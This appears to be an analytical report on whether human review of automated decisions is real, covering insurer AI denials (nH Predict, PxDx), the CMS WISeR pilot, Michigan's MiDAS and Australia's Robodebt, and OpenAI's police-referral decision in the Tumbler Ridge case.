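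The evidence made public so far is mostly about pressure on staff. NaviHealth set a 2023 target to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and staff who missed it risked discipline, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in a newsletter critical of insurers. For a prediction of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. Employees could still have argued for a longer stay, but they would have had a strong reason not to.

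A 2024 Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase fits the families' account, but it would also fit a stricter policy that doctors applied themselves, so it can't show who made the decisions.

Judge John Tunheim dismissed several of the families' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the contract claims proceed because UnitedHealth had stated in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide. As with Cigna, the question is whether the insurer provided the human review it promised.

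The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to produce documents on how nH Predict works and whether the company designed it to supplant doctors, along with the internal AI Review Board's analysis of the tool. UnitedHealth must also disclose how it evaluated and paid the medical directors and coordinators who made recommendations, but it does not have to disclose the source code. The court expressly deferred the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

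The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the families until 14 September 2026 to submit expert evidence for a class action. In August they were also opposing UnitedHealth's late attempt to add a *filed-rate* defence (*Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). This defence generally bars damages based on prices that a regulator has approved, and the families want part of their premiums back.

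### Why the appeal success rate is not the error rate

The families' complaint alleges that about 90% of appeals against these denials succeeded, which many posts about the case report as a "90% error rate" for nH Predict. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 1,000 denials would lead to about two appeals and 1.8 reversals, so the 90% figure gives almost no indication of how many of the other 998 denials were wrong.

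Let a be the share of denials that somebody appeals, s the share of those appeals that succeed, and q the share of wrong denials among those that nobody appeals. If appeals always reach the right answer,

share of all denials that are wrong = a·s + (1 − a)·q

The insurers' data give the share of denials that were appealed (a) and the share of appeals that succeeded (s), but not the share of unappealed denials that were wrong (q). For Medicare Advantage in 2024, a was 0.115 and s was 0.807, so the share of all denials that were wrong was 0.093 + 0.885·q. That is 9.3% if every unappealed denial was correct, 13.7% if 5% of them were wrong, 53.5% if half were, and 97.8% if all were. With the nH Predict figures, the possible range is 0.18% to 99.98%.

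There are good reasons to think q is lower than s. Doctors probably put their effort into the strongest cases. Some appeals succeed because the doctor sends in a missing document, in which case the first reviewer may have been right based on the original file. But some patients with strong cases are too ill to appeal, don't know that they can, or decide that a $350 bill isn't worth seven months of letters. Nobody can work out the balance between these groups from the appeals alone.

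Politicians and journalists often skip this step. In 2023 Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers wrote to Cigna that about 80% of appealed Medicare Advantage denials were reversed. She argued, in a passage ProPublica quotes, that if Cigna's other plans were similar, PxDx was leading people to pay for care their insurance should have covered. She may have been right, but the reversal rate is weak evidence for her claim. The same is true of figures from federal investigators, cited by HEALTH CARE un-covered, which show that plans reversed about 95% of appealed denials of nursing-facility stays, and 97% of those naviHealth had processed.

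Reviewing a random sample of all denials, appealed or not, avoids the problem. The health department's inspector general did this in 2022 with denials from one week of June 2019, and found that 13% of the refused prior authorisation requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below the success rate on appeal, but if the same rate held in 2024, there would still have been hundreds of thousands of wrong denials that year.

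The newest appeal figures cover 2025 and come from a federal rule that requires insurers to publish such data. In the first round, 14 companies covering about 71 million people reported, according to LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of care for older people. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* found that the Medicare Advantage insurers among them denied 12% of standard requests and reversed 67% of the denials that patients or doctors appealed, though appeals were again rare. The reversal rate was 47% in Medicaid plans, which cover people on low incomes, and 43% in plans from the public insurance marketplaces.

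The 80.7% and 67% figures come from data that cover different insurers and count differently, so the change between them shouldn't be read as a trend. The new data also combine all services, so they can't show whether denials are concentrated in, say, nursing care. The inspector general's recent reports suggest that some denials are concentrated in particular services: KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) describes substantially higher denial rates for certain kinds of care after a hospital stay. Denial rates also vary by insurer. In 2025, Elevance denied 5% of standard Medicare Advantage requests and UnitedHealth denied 17% (MedCity News, 2026).

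### Rules that require a clinician

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, extends the state's older clinician-only rule to AI. An insurer's software must take into account the patient's medical history and circumstances, and may not rely only on group data. The software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed clinician competent in the clinical issues may do so, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history. Unlike Colorado's and California's general laws on automated decisions, SB 1120 requires human review before every such denial, even if no one requests it. The law does not cover Medicare Advantage plans or employers that pay their workers' claims themselves.

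Medicare Advantage has similar federal rules. Before a plan denies care as medically unnecessary, a physician or another health professional with relevant expertise must review the case, and the plan must base its decision on the patient's own circumstances. In 2024 guidance, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, said that plans may use software to predict the length of a stay but may not end a patient's coverage on the prediction alone.

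These rules specify who must decide and what they must consider. None of them sets a minimum time for a review.

### WISeR: AI review comes to traditional Medicare

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, rarely required prior authorisation before 2026. In January 2026, CMS began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. One technology company in each state uses AI to review requests for services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, including spinal steroid injections for pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* reports CMS's assurance that AI does not make the final decision to refuse payment, because any recommendation to refuse must come from a licensed clinician.

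A doctor can skip prior authorisation, but the same company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays. If the company objects, the patient may have to pay for treatment already given, as HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* points out. A safer way to avoid review is a "gold card" exemption, for which providers with a record of approved requests may qualify, according to Mondaq's *Medicare's New AI Payment Review Model*. This is a standing permission of the kind AWS accepts for routine work. Its main risk is that a provider's habits change after the exemption is granted.

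Critics have focused on how CMS pays the companies, which receive a share of the savings from care that Medicare does not pay for. Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* puts that share at up to 20%. CMS says it penalises inappropriate decisions, but the penalties look small. EFF (the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group) sued for the programme's records and found that low quality scores reduce a company's payments by only 5–10%. A company due $200 for preventing a $1,000 procedure would still receive at least $180.

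The first good evidence on WISeR's effects came in October 2026, in a research letter by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. They compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. Over the first six months, visits for spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to other states, and visits for the other targeted services fell by 19.5%, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that the researchers saw no significant change in services outside the programme. This makes it more likely that WISeR caused the drop.

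Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. They measured the care patients received, so a refusal counts the same as a request a doctor never sent. Some doctors may have stopped proposing a treatment because of the paperwork. Their patients would not appear in any count of denials, and no clinician at the company would see their cases.

Two of the six companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, according to EFF. In Texas, officials estimated that the company approved 62% of requests at the first attempt. Doctors and patients in several states described long delays. Bill Curry, a 65-year-old rancher in Oklahoma, told CBS News (*Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*, 2026) that he spent ten hours on the road to get one injection because he had to make an extra trip for the approval.

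CMS requested information or corrective plans from at least four of the six companies in the first three months. The law firm Parker Poe (2026) notes that CMS's findings on Virtix, the company for Washington state, concerned late decisions, not the accuracy of the AI. In June Virtix told Healthcare Dive that it had not received a corrective action plan, but according to EFF's account of the records, CMS required one.

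CMS says the programme cuts inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care. Critics argue that busy clinicians will defer to the AI, so requiring a human decision offers little protection. Denial counts can't settle the disagreement, but it would help to know how often clinicians overrode the AI and whether independent doctors would have made the same decisions on a random sample of requests.

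### Does a mandatory signature prevent nominal review?

PxDx is strong evidence that requiring a doctor's sign-off does not ensure meaningful review. If ProPublica's account is right, a doctor signed each of the 300,000 denials, and Cigna could have reported that doctors reviewed 100% of them. Signing had become so quick that nobody needed to bypass it.

The requirement still gave patients grounds to sue Cigna, because California law and Cigna's own plans promised a clinician's decision. The same kind of promise has allowed the case against UnitedHealth to continue. But the sums are too small for most patients to sue on their own, and lawsuits are slow. If the Cigna trial begins in November 2027, it will start more than five years after the denials ProPublica described.

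Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built PxDx, objects that reviewing every denial properly would mean hiring many more doctors. At 12 minutes each, the pace in the benefits-office example, 300,000 denials would take 60,000 hours. Cigna would probably go back to paying most of the small claims instead of hiring those doctors. Patients with a $350 bill would benefit at the expense of whoever pays the premiums, and some of the money would go on unnecessary tests.

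Checking a sample takes much less time. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases each had cleared, and a regulator could use records like that to find reviewers who work implausibly fast. The regulator could then have independent doctors re-examine 1,000 random denials, including ones that nobody appealed. At 12 minutes each, that would take 200 hours, about twice as long as Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on all 300,000 denials.

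## Benefit-fraud systems in Michigan and Australia: human checks removed

In 2016 and 2017, Michigan's unemployment agency re-examined 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed and reversed about 70% of them. Software called MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) had made most of these findings without a person reviewing the case. In Australia, the scheme known as Robodebt raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between 2015 and 2019, after the government stopped having an officer check each case before demanding money.

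Both systems compared benefit records with wage or tax records and applied fixed rules to the mismatches, without using machine learning. Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan wrote in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* that MiDAS was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". Both systems are still relevant to the review of AI decisions, because human review can be skipped in the same ways whatever kind of software handles a case. Fixed rules are also easier to read and test than a trained model, so if officials could leave faulty rules running for years, they could do the same with a faulty model.

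### How MiDAS turned a mismatch into a fraud finding

By 2010, after the financial crisis, the Michigan agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion. Carr (2024) reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that the state's auditor found the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years. The agency bought MiDAS to find overpayments and recover the money. Kohl, a law professor who represented some of the people accused, writes in *Automated Stategraft*, a critical account, that the state also laid off many staff in favour of computerised processing.

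MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported with what each claimant had told the agency. When the two didn't match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire asking whether she had intentionally given false information, without stating what had raised the suspicion. She had 10 days to answer if she had chosen online contact and 14 if she used paper. Under the rules, missing the deadline counted as deliberate fraud. Some multiple-choice answers also led to a fraud finding, even if she indicated that she had not meant to mislead anyone. The software had no means of assessing intent, which is necessary for fraud.

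MiDAS then issued the finding, usually at night, and sent notices giving people 30 days to appeal. After that, it sent demands for repayment with interest and a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. If a person didn't pay, the state took their tax refunds and then part of their wages. Patti Cahoo, one of the plaintiffs in Lawson's court, had not answered a questionnaire in an online account she no longer checked. The agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty.

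Staff could carry out every stage of this process except sending the questionnaire, but they did not have to. Government Technology reported that MiDAS ran without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, on cases dating back as far as 2007.

CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm, had suggested to the agency that the software should only recommend a decision and that an examiner should review it. An examiner who disagreed with the software would have needed a manager's approval. That would have made agreeing easier, but a person would at least have looked at each case. CSG had also suggested making it clear to claimants that the form concerned fraud and that they were required to answer. But the agency's new form left out the facts behind the accusation and didn't warn claimants about the consequences of not answering.

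### What the re-examination found

*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) gives the results for every unappealed fraud finding from October 2013 to August 2015.

| Who made the finding | Cases | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Total | 62,784 | About 70% |

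The 93% error rate usually given in news reports and court papers covers only some of the findings. It comes from an earlier stage of the review, when the agency had re-examined 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017).

A reversal did not always mean that the claimant owed nothing. The agency said that in most reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended fraud. The data matching had often found a real overpayment, and the rules then added an accusation of intentional fraud. That accusation was the part of the decision that most needed a human reviewer, and it multiplied the amount the claimant was billed.

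The error rate in the table is about half as high for cases that investigators handled. Investigators may have helped, but the agency didn't assign cases to them at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start. A reversal rate of 44% is also very poor for cases that a person had handled. One reason is that staff who made fraud findings applied the same rules as the software. Another plaintiff's file, that of Michelle Davison, lists employees' names beside almost every stage. They still found that she had committed fraud, after she failed to answer a questionnaire that the agency had mailed to an address where she says she no longer lived. If the rules dictate the answer, a person can complete every step and still provide only nominal review.

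Another reason was the way the agency estimated wages. Employers reported pay quarterly and claimants reported it weekly, so the agency spread each quarter's wages evenly across the weeks. This practice accounted for 72% of the reversals in the first 14,454 staff-involved cases that the agency re-examined in 2017, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Khadija Cole's file recorded wages of exactly $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks. Few hourly workers earn the same amount every week for three months, so an examiner with time to think about the file might have questioned the figures.

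### Robodebt: a year's income in 26 equal parts

Australia's Department of Human Services had matched benefit records with tax records for years before Robodebt. A large mismatch used to trigger a manual review. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, searching each one for relevant information and making further enquiries. At that pace they would have needed more than 20 years to reach everyone Robodebt eventually billed. Robodebt treated the mismatch itself as the evidence for a debt.

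The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the calculation. The software took a person's annual income from tax office records, divided it by the 26 fortnights in a year, and compared this average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the software inferred that they had under-reported their income.

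Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in a year by working full-time for 13 fortnights at A$2,000 each. In the other 13, she has no job, truthfully reports no income and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. The software spreads her earnings evenly over the year, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight. Under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, that income would reduce it by A$450. The software therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 for each of her 13 fortnights on benefits and bills her for A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

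The tax office has her annual income right. The error arises because averaging assigns half of it to fortnights when she was not working. Averaging is reliable only for people with steady pay, who are less likely to need benefits for part of a year. An expert who reported to the Royal Commission on the scheme wrote in The Conversation that students were particularly exposed, because the academic and tax years don't coincide.

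The student could avoid the debt by proving what she had earned in each fortnight. The scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so she might have needed payslips from an employer she had left years earlier. Under the old system, an officer had to look for evidence of a debt before raising one. Robodebt shifted that work to the recipient, and the department demanded the money if she did not produce the evidence. As in Michigan, a person who never saw the letter was treated the same as one who had no defence.

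The Royal Commission, an independent public inquiry that reported in July 2023, concluded that the scheme was flawed from the start. Averaging often produced wrong results, did not comply with social security law, and caused suffering for recipients and their families. The commission heard evidence from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

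### Appeals that corrected one case at a time

The Michigan review measured how often decisions were wrong when nobody appealed, which the health insurers' data do not show. Appeals had resolved only 4,955 of the fraud cases from the period, or about 7% of the total. Judges affirmed just 8% of the fraud findings that reached them, according to a state audit described in FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016). The other 92% includes cases that judges dismissed or sent back, which were not all clear wins, but even if all of them are counted as wins, appeals corrected fewer than one in ten of the wrong findings.

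Anyone with a fraud finding could formally appeal. They could go first to the agency, then to a hearing before an administrative law judge, a possible rehearing, an appeal commission and finally the state courts, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (Sixth Circuit, 2023). But most claimants learned of the finding only after the 30-day appeal deadline had passed, according to a summary of the same court's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), which dealt with the plaintiffs' allegations before trial.

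The evidence supports much of that complaint. MiDAS reopened old claims, so many of the accused had stopped dealing with the agency years before. An earlier opinion from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes questionnaires sent to dormant online accounts and people who received none. Those who did get the findings received two notices with the same title and form number but different contents. The agency did not say in either notice that it could accept a late appeal for good cause.

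Appealing on time didn't necessarily stop collection either. In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. He protested within the deadline, but the hearing office sent the matter back to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015. Three months later the agency reviewed the information he had submitted and declared its findings void, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). By April 2015 the backlog of appeals waiting for hearings had passed 26,000.

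Australians could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Community Legal Centres Australia points out that the tribunal's first tier rejected income averaging in many decisions, yet the scheme continued until 2019. Each decision settled only one person's debt, so the department could comply with it while applying the same calculation to everyone else.

The recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) suggest that tribunal rulings against averaged debts were not reaching senior officials. The commission asked the welfare agency to set up a system for identifying first-tier decisions that raised significant legal issues and bringing them to those officials' attention, and it asked the tribunal's successor to publish the important ones. Without publication, a recipient fighting an averaged debt had no easy way to find out that others had already won.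 The commission also wanted the agency to pause recovery while a person disputes a debt, which would have protected someone in Bauserman's position from collection during the dispute.

Robodebt ended after lawyers challenged its use of income averaging. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, a senior legal adviser to the government, advised that aspects of the averaging did not comply with the law. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful later that year. The government then stopped raising debts based only on averaged income, cancelled the existing ones and promised to repay what it had collected.

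### What the courts and settlements returned

Mortgage Business reported that Robodebt issued A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government collected more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people and reached a A$1.2 billion settlement with them in 2020. The settlement includes refunds and cancelled debts as well as compensation. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation to settle a later claim.

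In Michigan, a settlement in a federal case led the agency to suspend collection and review the automated findings. By August 2017, the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. In 2022, the state's Supreme Court held that people could sue Michigan for damages if it took their property without due process. A settlement requiring the state to pay $20 million in compensation received final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

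Only 3,206 of the tens of thousands of people whom MiDAS had wrongly accused qualified for the settlement. It covered only those who first lost money on or after 9 March 2015, as Dwyer (2022) reported, although the software had been running since 2013. Lawyers put the group's losses at about $5.2 million, according to WXYZ. Each person who qualified got their losses back plus an equal share of $3 million, about $936, and people who had suffered particular hardship got more. The lawyers' fees came to about $6.6 million.

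In 2023 the Sixth Circuit granted immunity to two of the agency's supervisors because no earlier ruling had clearly established that this procedure was unlawful. The four remaining plaintiffs had not lost any current benefits, and the agency had sent each of them notices with a 30-day appeal period before it took any money. The chance to appeal counted in the officials' favour, even though few people used the appeal process.

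Michigan has since banned fraud findings that rest solely on a mismatch found by a computer and cut the maximum penalty from 400% to 100%. Federal guidance from 2023 also bars states from letting such systems decide cases without human review. But Kohl writes that the agency still treats findings as final if nobody appealed in time, and is still taking wages from some of the people affected.

### Why the missing step was hard to see from inside

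MiDAS recorded who moved each case from one stage to the next. When the software did it, the word "batch" appeared in place of an employee's name, so the agency could have counted the findings that no person had made. But an agency witness in the lawsuit reviewed the file of a claimant, Kristen Mendyk, and wrongly concluded that an examiner had found her guilty of fraud. The log showed "batch" completing the final stages within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

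The agency had also divided the work so that hardly anyone saw a whole case. According to a later opinion from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the collections unit treated every fraud finding as settled, and its head had no power to stop a collection. Her staff told callers who questioned a finding to hang up and call customer service. Another unit prepared files so that the state could oppose claimants' bankruptcies, but it had no procedure for checking whether the fraud was real.

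Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the fraud rules and that nobody acted on his advice. Sharon Moffet-Massey, the director from April 2014, said she had been unaware of any issues with the system. According to Kohl, the fund that received penalties and interest grew from $3 million to more than $69 million in about a year, which an agency under orders to find more fraud could easily have taken as a sign of success.

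Moffet-Massey switched off the automated fraud findings in August 2015, after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. A month later the U.S. Department of Labor told her that an automated system may not make such findings. Federal rules had all along required a qualified employee to establish the facts and decide. Her agency replied that it could find no limit on automated findings in the regulations.

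In Australia, the problem was partly concealment. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had legal advice from 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that a Cabinet committee approved in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal obstacle. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official, Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled the department's officers while they were preparing the proposal. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct, including Scott Morrison, then the minister and later prime minister.

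Public criticism led the department to pause the scheme in January 2017, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, opened an inquiry, giving an outsider a real chance to catch the error. Another official, Serena Wilson, intentionally misled the inquiry, according to the anti-corruption commission. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully, and it resumed and ran for more than two years. Macdonald (2023) recounts in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* that lower-ranking public servants told the Royal Commission they had felt silenced when they raised concerns.

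Both governments saved the cost of reviewing each case, k in the routing rule, while the cost of errors, L, fell on people who had little power to shift it back to the government. Either government could have discovered the problem without reviewing every case. Re-examination overturned 85% of the findings that MiDAS made alone, so a supervisor who reopened 20 of them at random could have expected to find about 17 wrong. The Australian department could have asked a few dozen employers for fortnightly pay records and compared them with its averages before it sent the first bill.

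## OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge account: a discretionary referral to the police

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager from the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge, over conversations about gun violence. Employees reviewed the account and banned it, but the company did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five pupils and an education assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself.

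Unlike the agencies in Michigan and Australia, which had taken people out of most decisions, OpenAI had people review the case. But the company did not take the final step, an optional referral to the police.

### From an automated flag to a police referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a statement published on 28 April, describes how a case moves up.

| Tier | Who reviews | What opens it | What can follow |
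|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Software | Runs across the service | A flag, or nothing |
| First review | Trained reviewers | A flag | Dismissal, a ban or escalation |
| Investigation | Staff using structured criteria, with mental-health and behavioural experts for difficult cases | Signs of potentially serious real-world harm | A decision on whether to notify the police |
| Police | Officers | Notice from OpenAI | Whatever the police decide |
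| Appeal | OpenAI | A request from the banned user | OpenAI confirms or reverses the ban |

Reviewers read a flagged conversation together with the messages around it and the user's behaviour over time, because software can detect a worrying signal without correctly identifying what the person meant. Only a small share of cases reach the investigation tier.

Users banned by OpenAI can appeal by email, and the company "may reassess" the case, according to its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026). Appeals can't correct a mistaken decision not to call the police, because the people in danger don't know that anyone made it.

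### What happened to the account

Van Rootselaar described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT over several days that June. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, and management decided against it, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*.

OpenAI explained its decision in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, on 26 February 2026. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote that human reviewers had considered whether the account broke the rules and whether it warranted a referral. They banned the account, but the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold. OpenAI also defended having a high threshold, telling Global News in *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally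 7 months before tragedy* (2026) that police who turn up unannounced can distress a young person and their family.

The victims' lawyers give a different account, reported in NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). They allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the decision. Kwon said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that public relations plays no role in such decisions.

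No court has settled who decided. The two sides may disagree less about the conversations than it seems. OpenAI's threshold required a threat to be both credible and imminent, and the investigators allegedly found this one credible. They could have believed that Van Rootselaar might shoot someone, and a manager could have agreed but seen no sign in the messages that an attack would come soon.

This matches the form of bypass in the benefits-office example in which an operator declines to escalate. OpenAI needed no one else's consent, and the public learned of the decision only because the Journal reported it after the shooting. Without the shooting, this would probably have remained one of many closed accounts.

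After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI's system for spotting returning offenders missed. O'Leary wrote that the company found the account only after the police had named the shooter. The FBI told Canadian investigators about both accounts on 15 February, five days after the attack, according to police documents described in Narcity's *Court documents reveal confusion around number of shooters in Tumbler Ridge killings*. In March the RCMP said that OpenAI, which had disclosed the accounts voluntarily, was not under investigation.

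A referral in June would have reached police who knew things about Van Rootselaar that OpenAI didn't. The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* reports a history of mental-health contacts with the police, and an officer could have read the chats alongside that record. It is much less clear whether this would have stopped the attack, since the earlier contacts had not and the attack came eight months later. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge* quotes the province's lawsuit as asserting that one telephone call "could have prevented the tragedy", and the evidence supports little more than that possibility.

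### From "may refer" to "we notify"

In August 2025, two months after it closed the account, OpenAI explained its practice in a blog post on mental health. If human reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, the company wrote, "we may refer it to law enforcement". Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* quotes the passage and the angry response to it. The reviewers could also ban users. OpenAI excluded cases of self-harm from referral for privacy reasons, according to TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed 'Dangerous'*.

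The April 2026 statement uses "we notify law enforcement" where the August one used "may". Read literally, the new wording requires the company to notify police once staff find an imminent threat, a step that was optional under the August wording.

The change is limited because someone still has to decide whether a risk is "imminent and credible", and the Tumbler Ridge case went no further than that decision. A manager who doesn't want to call the police can still avoid a referral by concluding that the risk isn't imminent. The promise is also only company policy, which OpenAI can change again, as it did between August and April.

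The change in the criteria probably matters more. OpenAI now accepts that a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack in ChatGPT. Mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that, under the new protocol, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 to the police if it discovered the account today.

That admission suggests that the software had flagged the right account and the reviewers had the right material, so the referral threshold kept the case from the police. But people who know the outcome are poor judges of what they would have done without knowing it. A better test would be to mix the account into a few hundred old cases, give them to reviewers who don't recognise it, and count how many of the other cases they also refer.

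O'Leary dates the work on the criteria to "several months" before the letter, so it began before the shooting. The letter does not mention re-examining accounts banned under the old criteria. Reviewing the previous year's bans for violence might have brought this account up again before the shooting.

Flexible criteria are harder for an outsider to check than a fixed rule such as "refer anyone who names a target and a date".

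### How a lower threshold changes the number of wrong referrals

Very few people who talk to a chatbot about violence are planning to commit it. The figures here are illustrative, except for the number of users, which comes from O'Leary's reference to "hundreds of millions of users".

Suppose ChatGPT has 500 million users, and 50 of them a year reveal a real plan to attack someone. The software flags 100,000 accounts, including 40 of those 50. Under a strict threshold, reviewers refer to the police half of the flagged users with real plans and 0.5% of the harmless ones. Under a looser threshold, they refer 80% of those with real plans and 5% of the harmless ones.

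| Threshold | Real plans referred | Harmless users referred | Share of referrals that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 20 | 500 | 3.8% |
| Looser | 32 | 4,998 | 0.6% |
| Refer every flagged account | 40 | 99,960 | 0.04% |

In general, let p be the share of flagged accounts with a real plan behind them, t the share of those that reviewers refer, and f the share of harmless flagged accounts that they refer. Then

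share of referrals that are real = p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

Here p is 0.0004, so the result depends mostly on f. Reviewers who correctly clear 95% of harmless users still refer about 156 harmless people to the police for every dangerous one.

Moving from the strict threshold to the looser one catches 12 more real plans and adds 4,498 wrong referrals, or about 375 for each extra plan. Referring every flagged account catches only eight more plans beyond that and adds nearly 11,900 wrong referrals for each. These numbers support loosening a strict threshold somewhat, but not referring every flagged account to the police. Neither change catches the ten plans that the software never flagged.

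Suppose there are 375 wrong referrals for each real plan, and the police prevent an attack in a quarter of the real cases. That makes about 1,500 wrong referrals for each attack prevented. Many people would accept that if an officer starts by checking records and making a phone call. But if armed officers go to every door, and one visit in 1,500 ends in a death, the policy causes about one death for each attack it prevents. That would still be worthwhile if the attacks were shootings that would each have killed eight people, but not if most of the threats would have ended in an injury.

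The answer also depends heavily on how rare real plans are. If there are five a year instead of 50, each extra plan caught comes with about 3,750 wrong referrals instead of 375. OpenAI has seen the real flags and decisions, so it could at least estimate some of these inputs.

### Should the law require a referral?

The argument for a legal duty to report is that OpenAI's mistakes harm different people. When it wrongly stays silent, the victims are usually strangers to it, whereas wrongly calling the police leaves it with an angry customer and perhaps bad press. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, complained to NPR that nobody inspects these safeguards except the companies that profit from the technology, and he favours required reporting over self-regulation. A duty would also give outsiders a requirement to enforce. British Columbia points out in its complaint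 that OpenAI's privacy policy in June 2025 already allowed it to share personal data with authorities to protect the public. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'* notes that the terms left calling the police optional.

Precedents for a mandatory duty include Canada's law on reporting online child sexual abuse material and California's requirement that psychotherapists protect third parties. One plaintiff, Mark Stacey, the husband of a victim, has invoked the California duty against OpenAI. The company replied in a November filing that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026) and Field's *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (2026). This argument may well succeed legally, but it fits poorly with earlier remarks by OpenAI's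 chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Al-Sibai, he wanted ChatGPT users to have the kind of privacy they have with a therapist, a lawyer or a doctor, but therapists' confidentiality comes with the duty to protect third parties.

Critics of a duty worry first about surveillance. Geist (2026), in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*, argues that conversations with a chatbot resemble private messages more than public posts. An earlier Canadian bill, which died in 2025, exempted private messaging and, with a narrow exception, did not require companies to search for harmful content. Its drafters added those safeguards after critics said a previous proposal would encourage platforms to monitor users and report them quickly to the police.

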